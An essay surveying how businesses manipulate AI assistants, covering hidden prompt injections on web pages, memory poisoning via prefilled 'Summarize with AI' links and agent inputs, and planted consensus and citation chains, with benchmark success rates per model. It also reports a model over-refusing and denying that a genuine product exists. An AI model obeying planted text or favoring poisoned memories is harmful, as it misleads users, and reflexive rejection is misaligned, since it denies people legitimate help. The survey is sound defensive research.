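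Hidden instructions are probably a poor choice for a seller in 2026, because the SafeGEO experiments showed that misleading copy can have the same effect. Anyone who inspects the page's code can also find hidden text, which is hard to explain away. Nestaas and colleagues had already noticed that Copilot sometimes recommended a product when the page merely greeted the assistant and praised the product. They warned that defenses against injected instructions may not stop this kind of persuasion, which is also harder to distinguish from ordinary SEO.

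### A button that leaves a note

A hidden instruction on a page affects an answer only if the assistant retrieves the page. Memory poisoning means getting an assistant to store a false or promotional note that shapes its later answers to the same user. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) quotes a security specialist who explains that a prompt injection typically stops working when the conversation ends, while an assistant may act on a planted memory weeks later.

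In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant instructions in assistants' memory. A link can open most major assistants with a request already filled in, and a company puts such a link behind a button beside an article. When a reader clicks the button, the assistant opens in the reader's own account and processes a request to summarize the article and to remember the company as a trusted source. The reader expects only the summary and has little reason to look for anything else.

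If the assistant complies, it saves the note, which has no effect until the reader asks about something the company sells. The assistant may then favor the company because it mistakes the note for the reader's own preference. In an invented example from Microsoft, a finance chief clicks a button on a blog post and forgets about it. Weeks later, the assistant strongly recommends a cloud provider it was told to favor, and the finance chief's company signs a contract worth millions.

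The button also gets around the main defense against instructions injected into web pages. Even a model that ignored all such instructions would receive the button's instruction as a message from its user.

### Fifty prompts from 31 companies

Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different prompts meant to plant promotional notes in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services and recipe sites. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Most of the published examples are instructions to treat the company as a trusted or authoritative source, but the most aggressive were meant to store a whole sales pitch.

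The researchers traced the practice to ready-made tools, including a free software package called CiteMET and plugins for websites. The makers advertise these tools as a way to build a presence in AI memory. A site owner who can install a plugin can use them.

OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary that wrongly puts the number of companies at over 50. A more serious misreading would be to treat the figures as a count of poisoned assistants, because Microsoft counted attempts. The number of answers that changed is

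clicks × share of clicks that leave a note × later questions per note × share of those answers that the note changes.

Microsoft published none of these four numbers. It reported that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behavior that people had reported earlier. But the researchers may have missed many attempts, because they looked at links in emails, and a button on a website doesn't have to appear in an email. *AI Recommendation Poisoning*, by the website-security vendor Reflectiz, later described such buttons on live marketing pages and on pages that compare a company with its competitors. Most of the prefilled links Reflectiz observed were harmless.

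LLMrefs, a company that tracks visibility in AI search, argues in *How ChatGPT memory works, reverse engineered* that share buttons are effective because ChatGPT stores only what users ask it to remember or confirm in conversation. Abhisek Dash's findings in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) contradict this account. Dash, who is not the Dash of the study on untrusted input, analyzed 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them on its own.

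ChatGPT's memory now relies even less on explicit requests. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes a new system that builds ChatGPT's memory in the background from many conversations. This could make the buttons less effective, because one odd request may count for little among hundreds of chats. But it could also help the company behind the button, because the conversation the button started can now become part of ChatGPT's memory even if ChatGPT never saved a separate note.

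### Notes planted without a click

AI agents that read a user's email and browse the web can pick up false memories without the user clicking a button. Dash and colleagues tested two such agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, by planting text in material the agents would normally process. On average, 50.46% of the attempts succeeded. Agents that saved and recalled information more freely were easier to poison.

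An agent may save something because a text contains an instruction to save it, because it has standing instructions to save anything relevant, or because it summarizes a long session when it runs out of room. An invented fact that sounds useful can therefore be saved without any command in the text, and repeating it across several sources makes it more likely to be kept in the summary. Filters that look for suspicious commands miss such facts. The 50.46% doesn't apply to "Summarize with AI" buttons because the study excluded text that arrives as the user's own message.

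Newer models still have this problem. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) tested a way to secretly plant memories in agents running six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method worked more reliably than seven earlier ones and held up against existing defenses. A planted memory may not take effect until later. In an example from *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), an agent reads an email with a false new address for a colleague, stores the address, and uses it when the user later asks to write to that colleague.

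These experiments concern security more than shopping, but a seller could use the same method. In TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, the security company Forcepoint warns that an agent can store hidden text from a web page in its memory as a "fact" and trust it weeks later in unrelated tasks.

### What an outside test can't find

A planted memory is harder to investigate than a planted page.

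| | Hidden instruction on a page | Planted note in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the altered answer | Anyone whose question brings up the page | One user |
| What it depends on | The assistant retrieving the page each time | The assistant saving the note once and recalling it later |
| How long it can last | Usually until the page changes or stops appearing in searches | Until the user or the system removes or replaces it |
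| Who can find it | Anyone who inspects the page | The user and the assistant's maker |

A journalist or a rival firm can put a customer's question to ChatGPT and check which pages the answer draws on. If they use a fresh account, though, the test can't reveal a note saved in the assistant's memory for that customer. The software that businesses buy to track their AI visibility can't detect the note either, unless it can see real users' accounts. Deleting the company's page doesn't remove the note, because it is stored separately.

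The method reaches fewer people, because each customer has to click. Most who do are already reading the company's website or emails. But they are also the people most likely to buy, and a company can influence them without ranking well in any search. Microsoft also warns that if the trusted site has comments or a forum, the assistant may trust whatever strangers post there.

### Remedies for a poisoned memory

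Users can already check the assistant's memory for suspicious notes. Microsoft advises them to check where a button leads before clicking, delete memories they don't recognize, and ask the assistant to explain a surprising recommendation. This advice helps people who know about the problem, but someone who clicked a button for a summary weeks ago has no reason to check the assistant's memory.

Memories have also become harder to review as they have become less like a list. Simon Willison complained in May 2025 that he used to be able to read ChatGPT's notes about him and delete the unhelpful ones, but that a new feature drawing on past chats had taken away that control. OpenAI has since added a memory summary that users can correct, and it shows sources under some answers, which can include a saved memory. But OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* cautions that the summary can omit details and that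 the sources may not show everything that shaped an answer. Deleting a conversation doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it, so a user has to remove both. Temporary chats avoid the problem because they don't create memories.

An assistant could instead ask for confirmation before it saves anything. Someone who asked only for a summary would then see a request to trust an unfamiliar company and could refuse. But the users in Abhisek Dash's study had about 26 memories each, and ChatGPT had created nearly all of them unprompted. If it had asked about every one, many people would probably have begun agreeing without reading. It would make more sense to ask only about notes that favor a business or come from outside material. Confirmation is also hard to use when the system keeps rewriting its memory in the background, because there is no single moment to ask.

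Provenance labels would record whether each note came from something the user typed, a prefilled link, a web page or an email. An assistant could then use a note about the user's vegan diet and disregard one in which a company praises itself. Dash, Ge and colleagues found that current agents can't robustly track where their memories came from. They also note that a model can't reliably tell where a passage came from once sources are mixed. The software around the model would therefore have to attach the label when the text arrives and keep it through every later summary. This should be fairly easy for the buttons, because the request arrives inside a link.

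With such labels, an assistant could refuse to save praise for a business unless the user had typed it. This would inconvenience users very little, since anyone who wants the assistant to favor Harlow & Daughter can type a sentence saying so.

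## Why some models endorse planted claims and others do not

A planted claim does little for a business until an assistant repeats it as advice. In March 2026, a televised consumer-protection investigation invented a fitness tracker, the Apollo-9, and spread fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials for it across the web. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that several chatbots then listed the tracker among their top choices when asked for a smart health bracelet. The question didn't name the Apollo-9, so the tracker had to compete with real products. This one case doesn't show how often such campaigns work or why some assistants resist them.

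Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, compared 13 models in a test called SearchGEO. (This is not the Chen who tested old search spam on AI systems.) They wrote 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology, and invented a product or service to promote for each question. Software between the model and the search engine supplied up to ten real Google results. For the manipulated runs, it replaced the top one or the top three with planted results. Each model answered every question once with clean results and six times with planted ones, for a total of 308 cases per model.

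The manipulation counted as successful if the answer recommended the invented product, even with a caveat such as "consult a professional". No model recommended an invented product when the results contained no planted claims.

| Kind of manipulation | What the researchers planted | Average success, 13 models | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Orders to the assistant in parts of a page that people can't see | 0.3% | 2.3% |
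| Hidden facts | False claims about the product in the same hidden places | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Misleading snippet | A search excerpt that praises the product, for a page that never mentions it | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Forged authority | One page that imitates an expert or institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Synthetic consensus | Three pages of different types that praise the product and don't mention one another | 24.8% | 72.7% |
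| Citation chain | An authoritative-looking page, a review that cites it, and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

The choice of model mattered even more than the kind of manipulation.

| Model | All six kinds | Synthetic consensus | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.8% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.4% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
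| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 14.4% | 29.5% | 40.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 72.7% | 65.9% |

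Wherever the test included a larger and a smaller model from the same family, the smaller one did worse. Chen and colleagues warn that people on cheaper plans may be getting less reliable advice without knowing it. None of the 264 attempts on Claude Sonnet succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. In 15% of the unsuccessful citation-chain cases, the answer still moved noticeably toward the planted claim without recommending the product.

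These rates apply only when a manipulator's pages have already reached the top of the search results, as the researchers assumed. A firm that held the top three places on Google for "best VPN" would already be doing well without an assistant's recommendation. The exact position may not matter much, though, since the success rate for Gemini 3 Flash did not change significantly when the researchers moved the planted results to the middle or bottom of the list.

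GPT-5.4 mini came second in the ranking, but it also wrote the first drafts of the planted pages and judged the answers, which may have biased the result. To check, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 rejudge a sample of GPT-5.4 mini's answers, and it agreed with the original judgments every time. When Opus rewrote a sample of the planted pages, GPT-5.4 mini's results hardly changed. These checks make serious bias unlikely, but no second model has judged all the answers.

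All 13 models now have successors, but the differences between companies may persist. In the November test by Kong and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely preferred the optimized page, while Gemini 3.6 usually did. But GPT-6 usually preferred it too, so GPT-5.4 mini's good result does not predict how OpenAI's later models behave.

### False evidence works better than orders

Gemini 3 Flash almost never obeyed the hidden instructions, but it was eight times as likely to recommend the product when a made-up research finding was hidden in the same places. Chen and colleagues argue that safety training has taught models to refuse orders in web pages, but false evidence contains no order and leaves the model to draw the conclusion itself.

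The low figure for misleading snippets may not hold when an assistant sees only the excerpt and has nothing to check it against. In this test, the model could also receive the page's text, so it could notice that the page never mentioned the product. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that models often answer from search excerpts without opening the pages.

The success rate also depended on the subject of the question. Averaged over all models and kinds of manipulation, it was 22% for consumer technology and 19% for law, but only 7% for health and 5% for finance. One likely reason is that a useful answer about password managers has to name a brand, whereas general advice is often enough for someone saving for retirement.

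Early research suggested that signs of credibility had little influence on models. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan et al., 2024) gave models real web pages that disagreed on questions such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. The models' answers mostly matched the page most relevant to the question. References and a confident tone made no difference or made a page slightly less convincing.

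Later studies found that models do respond to the source a statement is attributed to. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting claims about invented people and products, each attributed to an invented source. Eleven favored claims attributed to both government agencies and newspapers over those attributed to private individuals and social media accounts. This preference is sensible if the attribution is true. But *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives a statement even when nothing confirms the attribution. Businesses can exploit this by forging authority, because anyone can put an institution's name on a page.

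### Three reviews, one author

Synthetic consensus works because of a mistake in counting. Suppose an assistant starts with even odds that Harlow & Daughter is a good plumbing firm, and that a customer is twice as likely to praise a good firm as a bad one. Each independent favorable review then doubles the odds. Reviews that share an origin should count for less. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula, in which *k* sources whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* are worth

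*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. The formula is exact for measurements with normally distributed errors and only approximate for reviews. For three reviews with a correlation of 0.8, it gives 3/2.6, or about 1.15.

| What the assistant finds | Worth in independent reviews | Odds that the firm is good | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer's review | 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Reviews by three unconnected customers | 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
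| One review copied onto three sites | 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Reviews by three housemates about the same repair | 1.15 | 2.2 to 1 | 69% |
| Three reviews that the firm wrote itself | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Reviews from housemates who all saw the same repair add little to one another. Reviews that a repair firm writes about itself should count for nothing, because the firm would have written them whether its work was good or bad. An assistant that mistakes three of the firm's own reviews for those of unconnected customers will be 89% confident that the work is good when it should be 50% confident.

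Gemini 3 Flash behaved as if it were making this mistake. It recommended the product 39% of the time when given one source from a planted consensus, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single forged institutional page two or three times made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that the variety of sources matters and repetition does not. But they tested this on only one model, and the repeated page was a different kind of manipulation from the planted consensus.

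Other experiments suggest that repeating a claim can make models accept it if the copies appear under different names. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested how models judge false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2, a small open model, accepted 6% of the claims after one news report and 71% after three identical reports from three outlets. When all three came from one outlet, it accepted none. Such copies are common in real news, where the paper found near-copies from another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 articles.

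Repetition can sway some models even without different source names. The open models that Schuster and colleagues tested preferred a government agency's claim to a social media account's until the researchers showed them the account's claim twice. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, challenged four models' answers to controversial yes-or-no questions. Paraphrases of one document reversed 70–77% of the answers, compared with 63–68% for separate documents. However, when separate documents did reverse an answer, it took fewer of them. The finding that repetition is harmless may therefore not extend beyond Gemini 3 Flash.

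Some models stop treating copied reports as independent evidence when they are told about the copying. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the false claims after three copied reports, but none when a note identified them as reprints of one story. Phi-4, a smaller model, still accepted 82% with the note. Shao and colleagues tested newer models on puzzles that specified how reliable each report was, which reports shared a source and how closely they depended on it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost perfectly, but Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three exact copies the weight of 2.9 independent reports.

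The best current models can do the arithmetic when told which sources are connected, but on the web nobody tells them, and a seller who plants reviews hides the connection. Even knowing about the connection may not be enough. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) found that models checking medical claims gave too much credit to several papers from the same clinical trial, and that recognizing the shared origin did not reliably prevent this.

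A blanket rule to count each source once isn't a good fix. When Shao and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol that rule, both followed it exactly, and their answers got worse whenever reports with the same source label were independent. An assistant following this rule might treat three honest customers as one because they posted on the same review site.

### Warning the model

Chen and colleagues also tried a defensive prompt based on guidance from OWASP, an organization that publishes advice on software security. The prompt told the model to rank sources by reliability, treat web content as possibly hostile, and require two or three independent sources before accepting a claim. They also ran the same models inside the OpenClaw agent, with nearly all its usual settings.

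| Model | No defense | Defensive prompt | Inside OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The prompt completely stopped hidden facts from working on Gemini 3 Flash, but the citation chain worked slightly more often with the prompt (68.2%) than without it (65.9%). This is unsurprising, because someone who plants three pages has supplied the three sources the prompt asks for. The prompt helps against synthetic consensus only if the model can tell whether the sources are independent.

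OpenClaw made two of the models safer and Gemini slightly less safe. The models differed most on forged authority, where Gemini's rate rose from 27.3% to 59.1% while DeepSeek's fell from 22.7% to 11.4%. The researchers don't know which part of OpenClaw was responsible. A company that builds a shopping assistant therefore has to test the finished product rather than rely on somebody else's test of the underlying model.

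Making the model check the evidence before it ranks anything seems to help more than a defensive prompt. In the SafeGEO experiments on misleading seller pages, Wen and colleagues had models first list the evidence for and against each important claim. On Qwen3.6 27B, an open model, this cut the share of unsuitable products that reached the top three from 78.3% to 39.1%, while a defensive prompt cut it only to 67.3%. Asking the model to give a reason and a citation for each recommendation, without a separate check, raised the share to 85.8%. But even 39.1% is far above the 8.1% for truthful pages. The models in this test also had other sources with the correct facts, which may not exist for a product that somebody has just invented.

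Searching more doesn't reliably stop models from endorsing planted claims. Bi and colleagues tested ten AI agents that could run searches and open pages over several rounds. The researchers kept each false claim the same but increased its apparent support, from a bare assertion to ratings, certificates and user feedback. As the apparent support grew, the agents became worse at recognizing the false evidence. A cautionary prompt made them check more often, but agents that had begun to favor an invented brand seldom dropped it after checking.

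Users can't count on an assistant to detect afterwards that it was manipulated. On SearchGEO's consumer technology questions, models gave their own manipulated answers an average credibility score of 0.61 out of 1, while a judge without information about the manipulation gave them 0.30. When Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document had most influenced its answer, it was right only 26% of the time. Asking an assistant to explain a surprising recommendation, as Microsoft advises, may therefore produce a convincing but wrong explanation.

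### What suspicion costs

The most resistant models resisted in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged planted results as possibly coordinated and answered from the other results. GPT-5.4 mini searched only 1.4 times per case on average, and Chen and colleagues infer that it relied on its training instead.

Both approaches failed in a further test, in which the researchers asked for "skills", add-ons that let an AI agent do things such as book travel or run a payroll. GPT-5.4 mini had a near-perfect record on ordinary products, but when three planted sources recommended an invented skill for OpenClaw, it accepted the skill in all ten cases and supplied the command to install it. Such software could do real damage. Claude Sonnet accepted none of the invented skills.

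But Sonnet was no more helpful with ordinary search results, where nothing had been planted. It gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases, and in eight it denied that OpenClaw or a way to add skills to it was genuine. When the researchers changed four of the tasks so that the skill only read information, Sonnet stopped denying this but still gave only one useful answer. It also made no false rejections in 11 questions about another agent and various developer tools. The evidence for false rejection therefore comes from one product and a few questions.

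SearchGEO's main ranking couldn't show whether a model wrongly rejects genuine products it doesn't know, because all the products SearchGEO promoted were invented. A model that recommended only well-known brands would have scored a perfect 0.0%. If an assistant comes across 100 unfamiliar firms, of which 95 are genuine and five are invented, rejecting them all avoids five bad recommendations but also excludes 95 genuine businesses.

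Such caution would hurt new and small firms most, because they have few independent reviews and appear rarely or not at all in a model's training data. Claude never recommended Burke's invented deodorant, which was the right result, but a real start-up with a three-page website and one launch post would have looked much the same. Its established competitors would then gain an advantage they had not earned.

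If assistants reject any business whose praise looks coordinated, a dishonest firm could plant clumsy praise for a rival to get it rejected, as some firms once did with bad links. None of these studies tested whether that works.

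## Where optimization ends and manipulation begins

An assistant that tries to reject manipulated pages needs a way to tell them from honest ones, and so does a business that wants to stay honest. Google defines spam as "techniques used to deceive users or manipulate our Search systems into featuring content prominently", and its policy now also covers attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search results. But this definition can't explain what manipulation is, because it uses the word "manipulate". It is also a company's rule for its own product. Rutgers' *Platforms Can't Settle on Appropriate Engagement-Boosting Practices* reports that researchers who studied how social media companies police such practices concluded that the rules seem to reflect commercial interests more than a coherent idea of manipulation.

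Philosophers haven't agreed on a definition either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery or as pressure. Some philosophers doubt that any definition can cover all the cases. Assistants complicate the question because a business influences the person through a model, and the person may never see the text the business used to do it.

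There are at least six plausible tests of manipulation, and each has a serious flaw.

### False statements

The simplest test is whether the content is true, which rules out invented customers and made-up statistics. Two of the four conditions Martinez proposes for honest GEO concern truth: a rewrite must preserve the facts and qualifications of the original, and its statistics, reviews and references must be verifiable.

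An honest mistake also fails the test. If Harlow & Daughter forgets to update its opening hours, its page is false, but the firm hasn't manipulated anyone. The more serious objection is that a business can mislead people without saying anything false. Some of the misleading pages in the SafeGEO experiments did this by leaving out a limitation of the product. Every seller leaves things out, so a ban on incomplete pages would apply to all of them. An omission is easier to condemn when the missing fact determines whether the product meets the need the customer described.

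### Hidden text

Google bans text that a site adds solely to manipulate search engines and that visitors can't easily see, such as white words on a white background. It has to allow many other kinds of invisible text, including menus that open with a click and descriptions for software that reads pages aloud to blind people. A newspaper may also let Google's crawler read articles that other visitors have to pay for. A ban on all hidden text would therefore block harmless text and miss harmful text that is visible, such as fake reviews. A seller could also get around such a ban by moving an instruction to the assistant from white text into a visible footer that nobody reads.

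A better test is whether the business would mind its customers reading the text. Harlow & Daughter would not mind them reading the boiler description it wrote for blind visitors, but it would not want them to see a line telling assistants to ignore every other plumber.

Another way to fix the test is to ask whether the influence is hidden, rather than whether the text is. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. According to the encyclopedia, this definition wrongly excludes nagging and guilt trips, which are manipulative but obvious. That objection matters less here, since businesses don't nag assistants in front of the customer. A fake review fits the definition well, because everyone can see the review but not the seller's part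 in it.

### Concealed sources

A separate test for sellers is whether they conceal who wrote or paid for the content. Google counts a link as spam if somebody received money or a free product for including it, unless the page's code marks the link as sponsored. Readers normally don't see that mark, so Google's rule protects its rankings. The duty to tell readers about a payment comes from advertising law.

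Payment doesn't make a statement less true, but readers have good reason to trust a paid comment less because, like a review that a firm writes about itself, it would have been favorable whether or not the business deserved it. Wen and colleagues discuss the objection that a sponsorship label lowers trust in a message even when the message is accurate, which punishes businesses for being open. But they also point out that if assistants pass on hidden promotion as neutral evidence, firms that hide their motives will do better than firms that advertise openly.

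### Ten happy customers

A firm that writes ten reviews under ten names is obviously manipulating by feigning agreement. When the reviewers are real, it is harder to say what counts as feigned agreement.

Suppose a good plumber pleases 90 customers out of 100 and a poor one pleases 50. If each asked ten customers at random for a review, the good plumber would get nine favorable reviews on average and the poor one five. If each asks only customers who were pleased, both can get ten out of ten. Every review is then sincere, unpaid and by a different person, but together they don't help show which plumber is better. An assistant that took them for a random sample would be misled as badly as by fakes. A test for manipulation would have to either condemn the common practice of asking satisfied customers to post a review or miss evidence as worthless as a fabricated consensus.

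### Reasons that a customer could use

The next test is whether what influenced the model would also be a reason for the customer to choose the product, if the customer could see it. A lower price would pass, but a string of gibberish or an order to the assistant would not. This test is close to the idea that manipulation bypasses reason, for which the standard example is subliminal advertising.

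The test would also count short paragraphs and clear headings as manipulation, because they may get a plumber's page read but give nobody a reason to hire the plumber. One could exempt whatever only helps an assistant find and understand a page, but with a language model the same sentence often affects the choice as well. The test also misses fake reviews, because the good experiences they describe would be excellent reasons to choose the firm if they were real. The encyclopedia notes a similar problem with manipulation between people, since exaggeration and guilt trips work partly through the victim's own reasoning.

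### Changes made for the machine

Many of Google's rules depend on purpose. They cover text, links and pages created "solely", "primarily" or "mainly" to influence rankings. *Web Spam Taxonomy*, by Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, mentions an even stricter definition, under which any change made to a page solely because search engines exist is spam. The paper's own definition covers every action intended to raise a page's ranking without improving its true value.

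In 2004, Search Engine Roundtable asked in *Web Spam (spamdexing) Taxonomy* whether adding a keyword to a company's name in a page title would be spam. A plumbing firm called Harlow & Daughter might add "plumber" to its page title only because of search engines, but the word also tells people what the firm does. Many small firms wouldn't have a website if nobody could search for them.

*From threat to opportunity* (2025) defines gaming a system as strategically trying to get a better outcome than its designer intended. This makes the designer's intention the standard instead of the user's interests. The definition is also hard to apply to a language model, because nobody at an AI company decided how much a subheading should affect whether the model recommends a plumber.

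### The same goal with different limits

Li and colleagues write that optimization and manipulation "differ in intent rather than mechanism", and they cite Martinez in support. But in Martinez's view, honest and hostile rewriting pursue the same goal through the same channel and differ in the limits the business observes. Besides the two conditions about truth, Martinez requires that the page inform the user rather than contain hidden commands to the model. The business must also disclose its commercial interest and not invent faults in its competitors. Wen and colleagues take the same view.

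Martinez and Wen have the stronger argument. Harlow & Daughter and a rival that invents reviews both intend to be recommended, but they differ in what they are willing to do for it. Intent does matter in a narrower sense, because a false claim is a lie only if the writer knew it was false, though nobody can tell that from reading the page.

The experiment by Li and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate optimization from manipulation. They rewrote ordinary web pages with seven GEO methods meant to keep the facts intact, and labeled every rewritten page an attack. An attack counted as successful if the answer used the page as a source. The researchers made these rewrites themselves, so no business's intentions, good or bad, were involved. They trained their defense to rank the rewritten pages below the originals, so it may also demote an honest firm that uses the same methods. They checked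 that the defense spared other useful pages, but did not test it on a separate group of honest rewrites.

Judging by apparent intent would be no safer. In *Responsible Generative Engine Optimization*, Huang, Cheng and Zeng (2026) propose a method that raises a text's ranking while making it seem less manipulative to readers. They also try to preserve the facts, but a less scrupulous firm could use the method to lower suspicion without doing so.

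### Seven hard cases

In the table, "yes" means the test counts the practice as manipulation. The forum comment is accurate, but its author doesn't reveal the payment. The brand briefing is a file of facts that a company publishes for AI systems. Anyone can open it, but few customers will find it. The maker of the superior product writes fake customer reviews that describe the product's real strengths.

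| Practice | False | Hidden from readers | Source or payment concealed | Feigned agreement | Gives the user no reason | Mainly for the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding true statistics to a product page | No | No | No | No | No | Possibly |
| Phrasing a page to match likely questions | No | No | No | No | Partly | Usually |
| Ranking oneself first on one's own list | Hard to say | No | Not on the page | No | Partly | Usually |
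| Truthful but paid forum comment | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Usually |
| Machine-readable brand briefing | No | Mostly | No | No | No | Yes |
| "Remember us" button | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Superior product with fake reviews | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Usually |

The test of purpose is the least useful because it flags nearly everything. The test of concealed sources works best, since it flags the comment, the button and the fake reviews but clears the statistics, the phrasing and the briefing. However, it would miss a firm that published invented statistics under its own name or hid instructions to the assistant on its own website. Martinez therefore requires a page to meet all four conditions, so a page that fails any one of them counts as manipulation.

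If a company publishes a list that ranks itself and discloses that it wrote the list, it seems unfair to blame the company when an assistant leaves out that disclosure. The company is harder to defend if it published the list because it expected the assistant to do so, although the list would look exactly the same.

A brand briefing for AI assistants is acceptable as long as it contains only information the company also gives its customers. It begins to resemble cloaking if it includes claims that aren't on the public website, and it is prompt injection if it contains orders for the assistant.

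Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina define spam in two ways, which can conflict when the promoted product is the best one. They first define it as an attempt to win a page an "unjustifiably favorable" position, given its true value. If fake reviews lift the best product to first place, one could argue that the position is justified and the reviews aren't spam. A few lines later, though, they count as spam any boost that doesn't improve the page's value, which includes fake reviews.

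The maker may feel entitled to cheat if its rivals fake their reviews too. Kozlowska (2021), in *Rethinking Gaming*, summarizes the sociologist Malte Ziewitz's research among British SEO consultants, who work in a gray area between good and bad practice, and asks whether a struggling small business may do what a big retailer like J.C. Penney may not. The encyclopedia distinguishes what manipulation is from when it is wrong. Hardship or dishonest rivals might make the small firm less blameworthy, but its fake reviews are still not honest evidence. Its customers may get the best product, but only because the firm happened to be selling it.

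### The best and cheapest smartphone

Nestaas and colleagues doubt that anyone can draw a clean line between manipulation and ordinary SEO. Good SEO practice is to match a page to the words people search for, and language models also favor text that closely matches the question. In one of their tests, the promoted camera was the only product in the answer 36% of the time when the planted text echoed the user's request, compared with 0% to 9% for other wordings. If a shop claims to sell "the best and cheapest smartphones", an assistant is therefore likely to recommend it to people who ask for exactly that, even if the claim is untrue or another page is more relevant. To stop this, a filter might have to check whether every persuasive claim is true. Nestaas and colleagues conclude that it is unclear how to defend fully against such methods.

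However, the example combines two acts. Matching the customer's words is praiseworthy SEO, but claiming to be the cheapest when a shop next door charges less is a lie. A filter can't easily detect the lie, but that doesn't undermine the distinction. The distinction is harder to apply to "best", which is too vague to be plainly false. Shoppers have learned to ignore the word in advertisements, but it may still influence a model.

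An AI company can also stop rewarding a practice without deciding that it is wrong. If a model gives too much weight to text that repeats the user's question, the company can try to correct that, much as Google did with links in blog comments. Some practices are clearly on one side or the other, even though the boundary is blurred. Nestaas and colleagues, for example, call some of their own techniques obviously malicious.

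Their argument still applies to a business that calls itself the best only because it knows an echo works. Such a business could argue that every page has to use some words, so it may as well use the ones that work. The encyclopedia considers a similar defense of deliberately influencing people's choices through the way one presents them. Passengers in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into one another, but this doesn't entitle one of them to push a rival for a job out of the door. In the same way, a business that has to choose some words is still responsible for choosing misleading ones. This is hard to judge from the page itself, though, because an innocent shopkeeper might have written the same one.

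### Advertising, persuasion, propaganda and hacking

A labeled advertisement may aim to influence a customer as strongly as a planted post does, but the customer knows it is an advertisement. Advertising might still manipulate people in other ways. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith thought it manufactured desires, while the philosopher Robert Arrington argued that it very seldom manipulates anyone. Labeling doesn't settle that dispute, because a label shows only that somebody paid for the message.

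In ordinary persuasion, a seller offers reasons under its own name and chooses the flattering ones. Customers expect this and can discount what they hear. The encyclopedia counts exaggeration among tactics that people could reasonably call manipulative, so a seller who speaks openly can still be manipulative, though customers at least know who is exaggerating.

Political propagandists can use the same techniques. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes manipulation as a means of getting people to do something they weren't initially inclined to do, which covers votes as well as purchases. Nestaas and colleagues also allow for manipulators with ideological motives. Most of the tests apply to propaganda too, but concealing one's identity is easier to justify in politics, because a dissident may have to hide from a government and someone paid to praise a business has no comparable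 reason to hide.

Computer intrusion is wrong because of how the text got onto a site. Google's policy on hacked content covers material that someone places without permission by exploiting a security flaw, even if the material is true. Posting a fake review isn't intrusion, because the forum lets everyone post. Hidden instructions are closer to intrusion. A firm that puts them on its own page doesn't break into anything, but it tries to take control of software that was only meant to read the page.

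### What an outsider can check

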